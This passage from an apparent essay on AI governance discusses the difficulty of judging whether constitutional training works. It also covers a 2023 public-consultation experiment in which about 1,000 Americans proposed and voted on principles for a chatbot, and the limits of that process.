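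Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a constitution has worked. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its constitutional method aligned them with human values, without any independent evaluation of that method. They also warn that researchers increasingly use other models instead of human judges, which could leave the public with fewer ways to challenge a system's values.

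Public consultation is one way to try to share this power. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. A tenant's vote counted as much as a landlord's. But the organisers decided whom to ask and how to turn the public's statements into principles for training, and people in other countries who might use such a chatbot had no vote. The participants also could not make Anthropic use the principles in its products, whereas tenants can vote out a council that ignores them.
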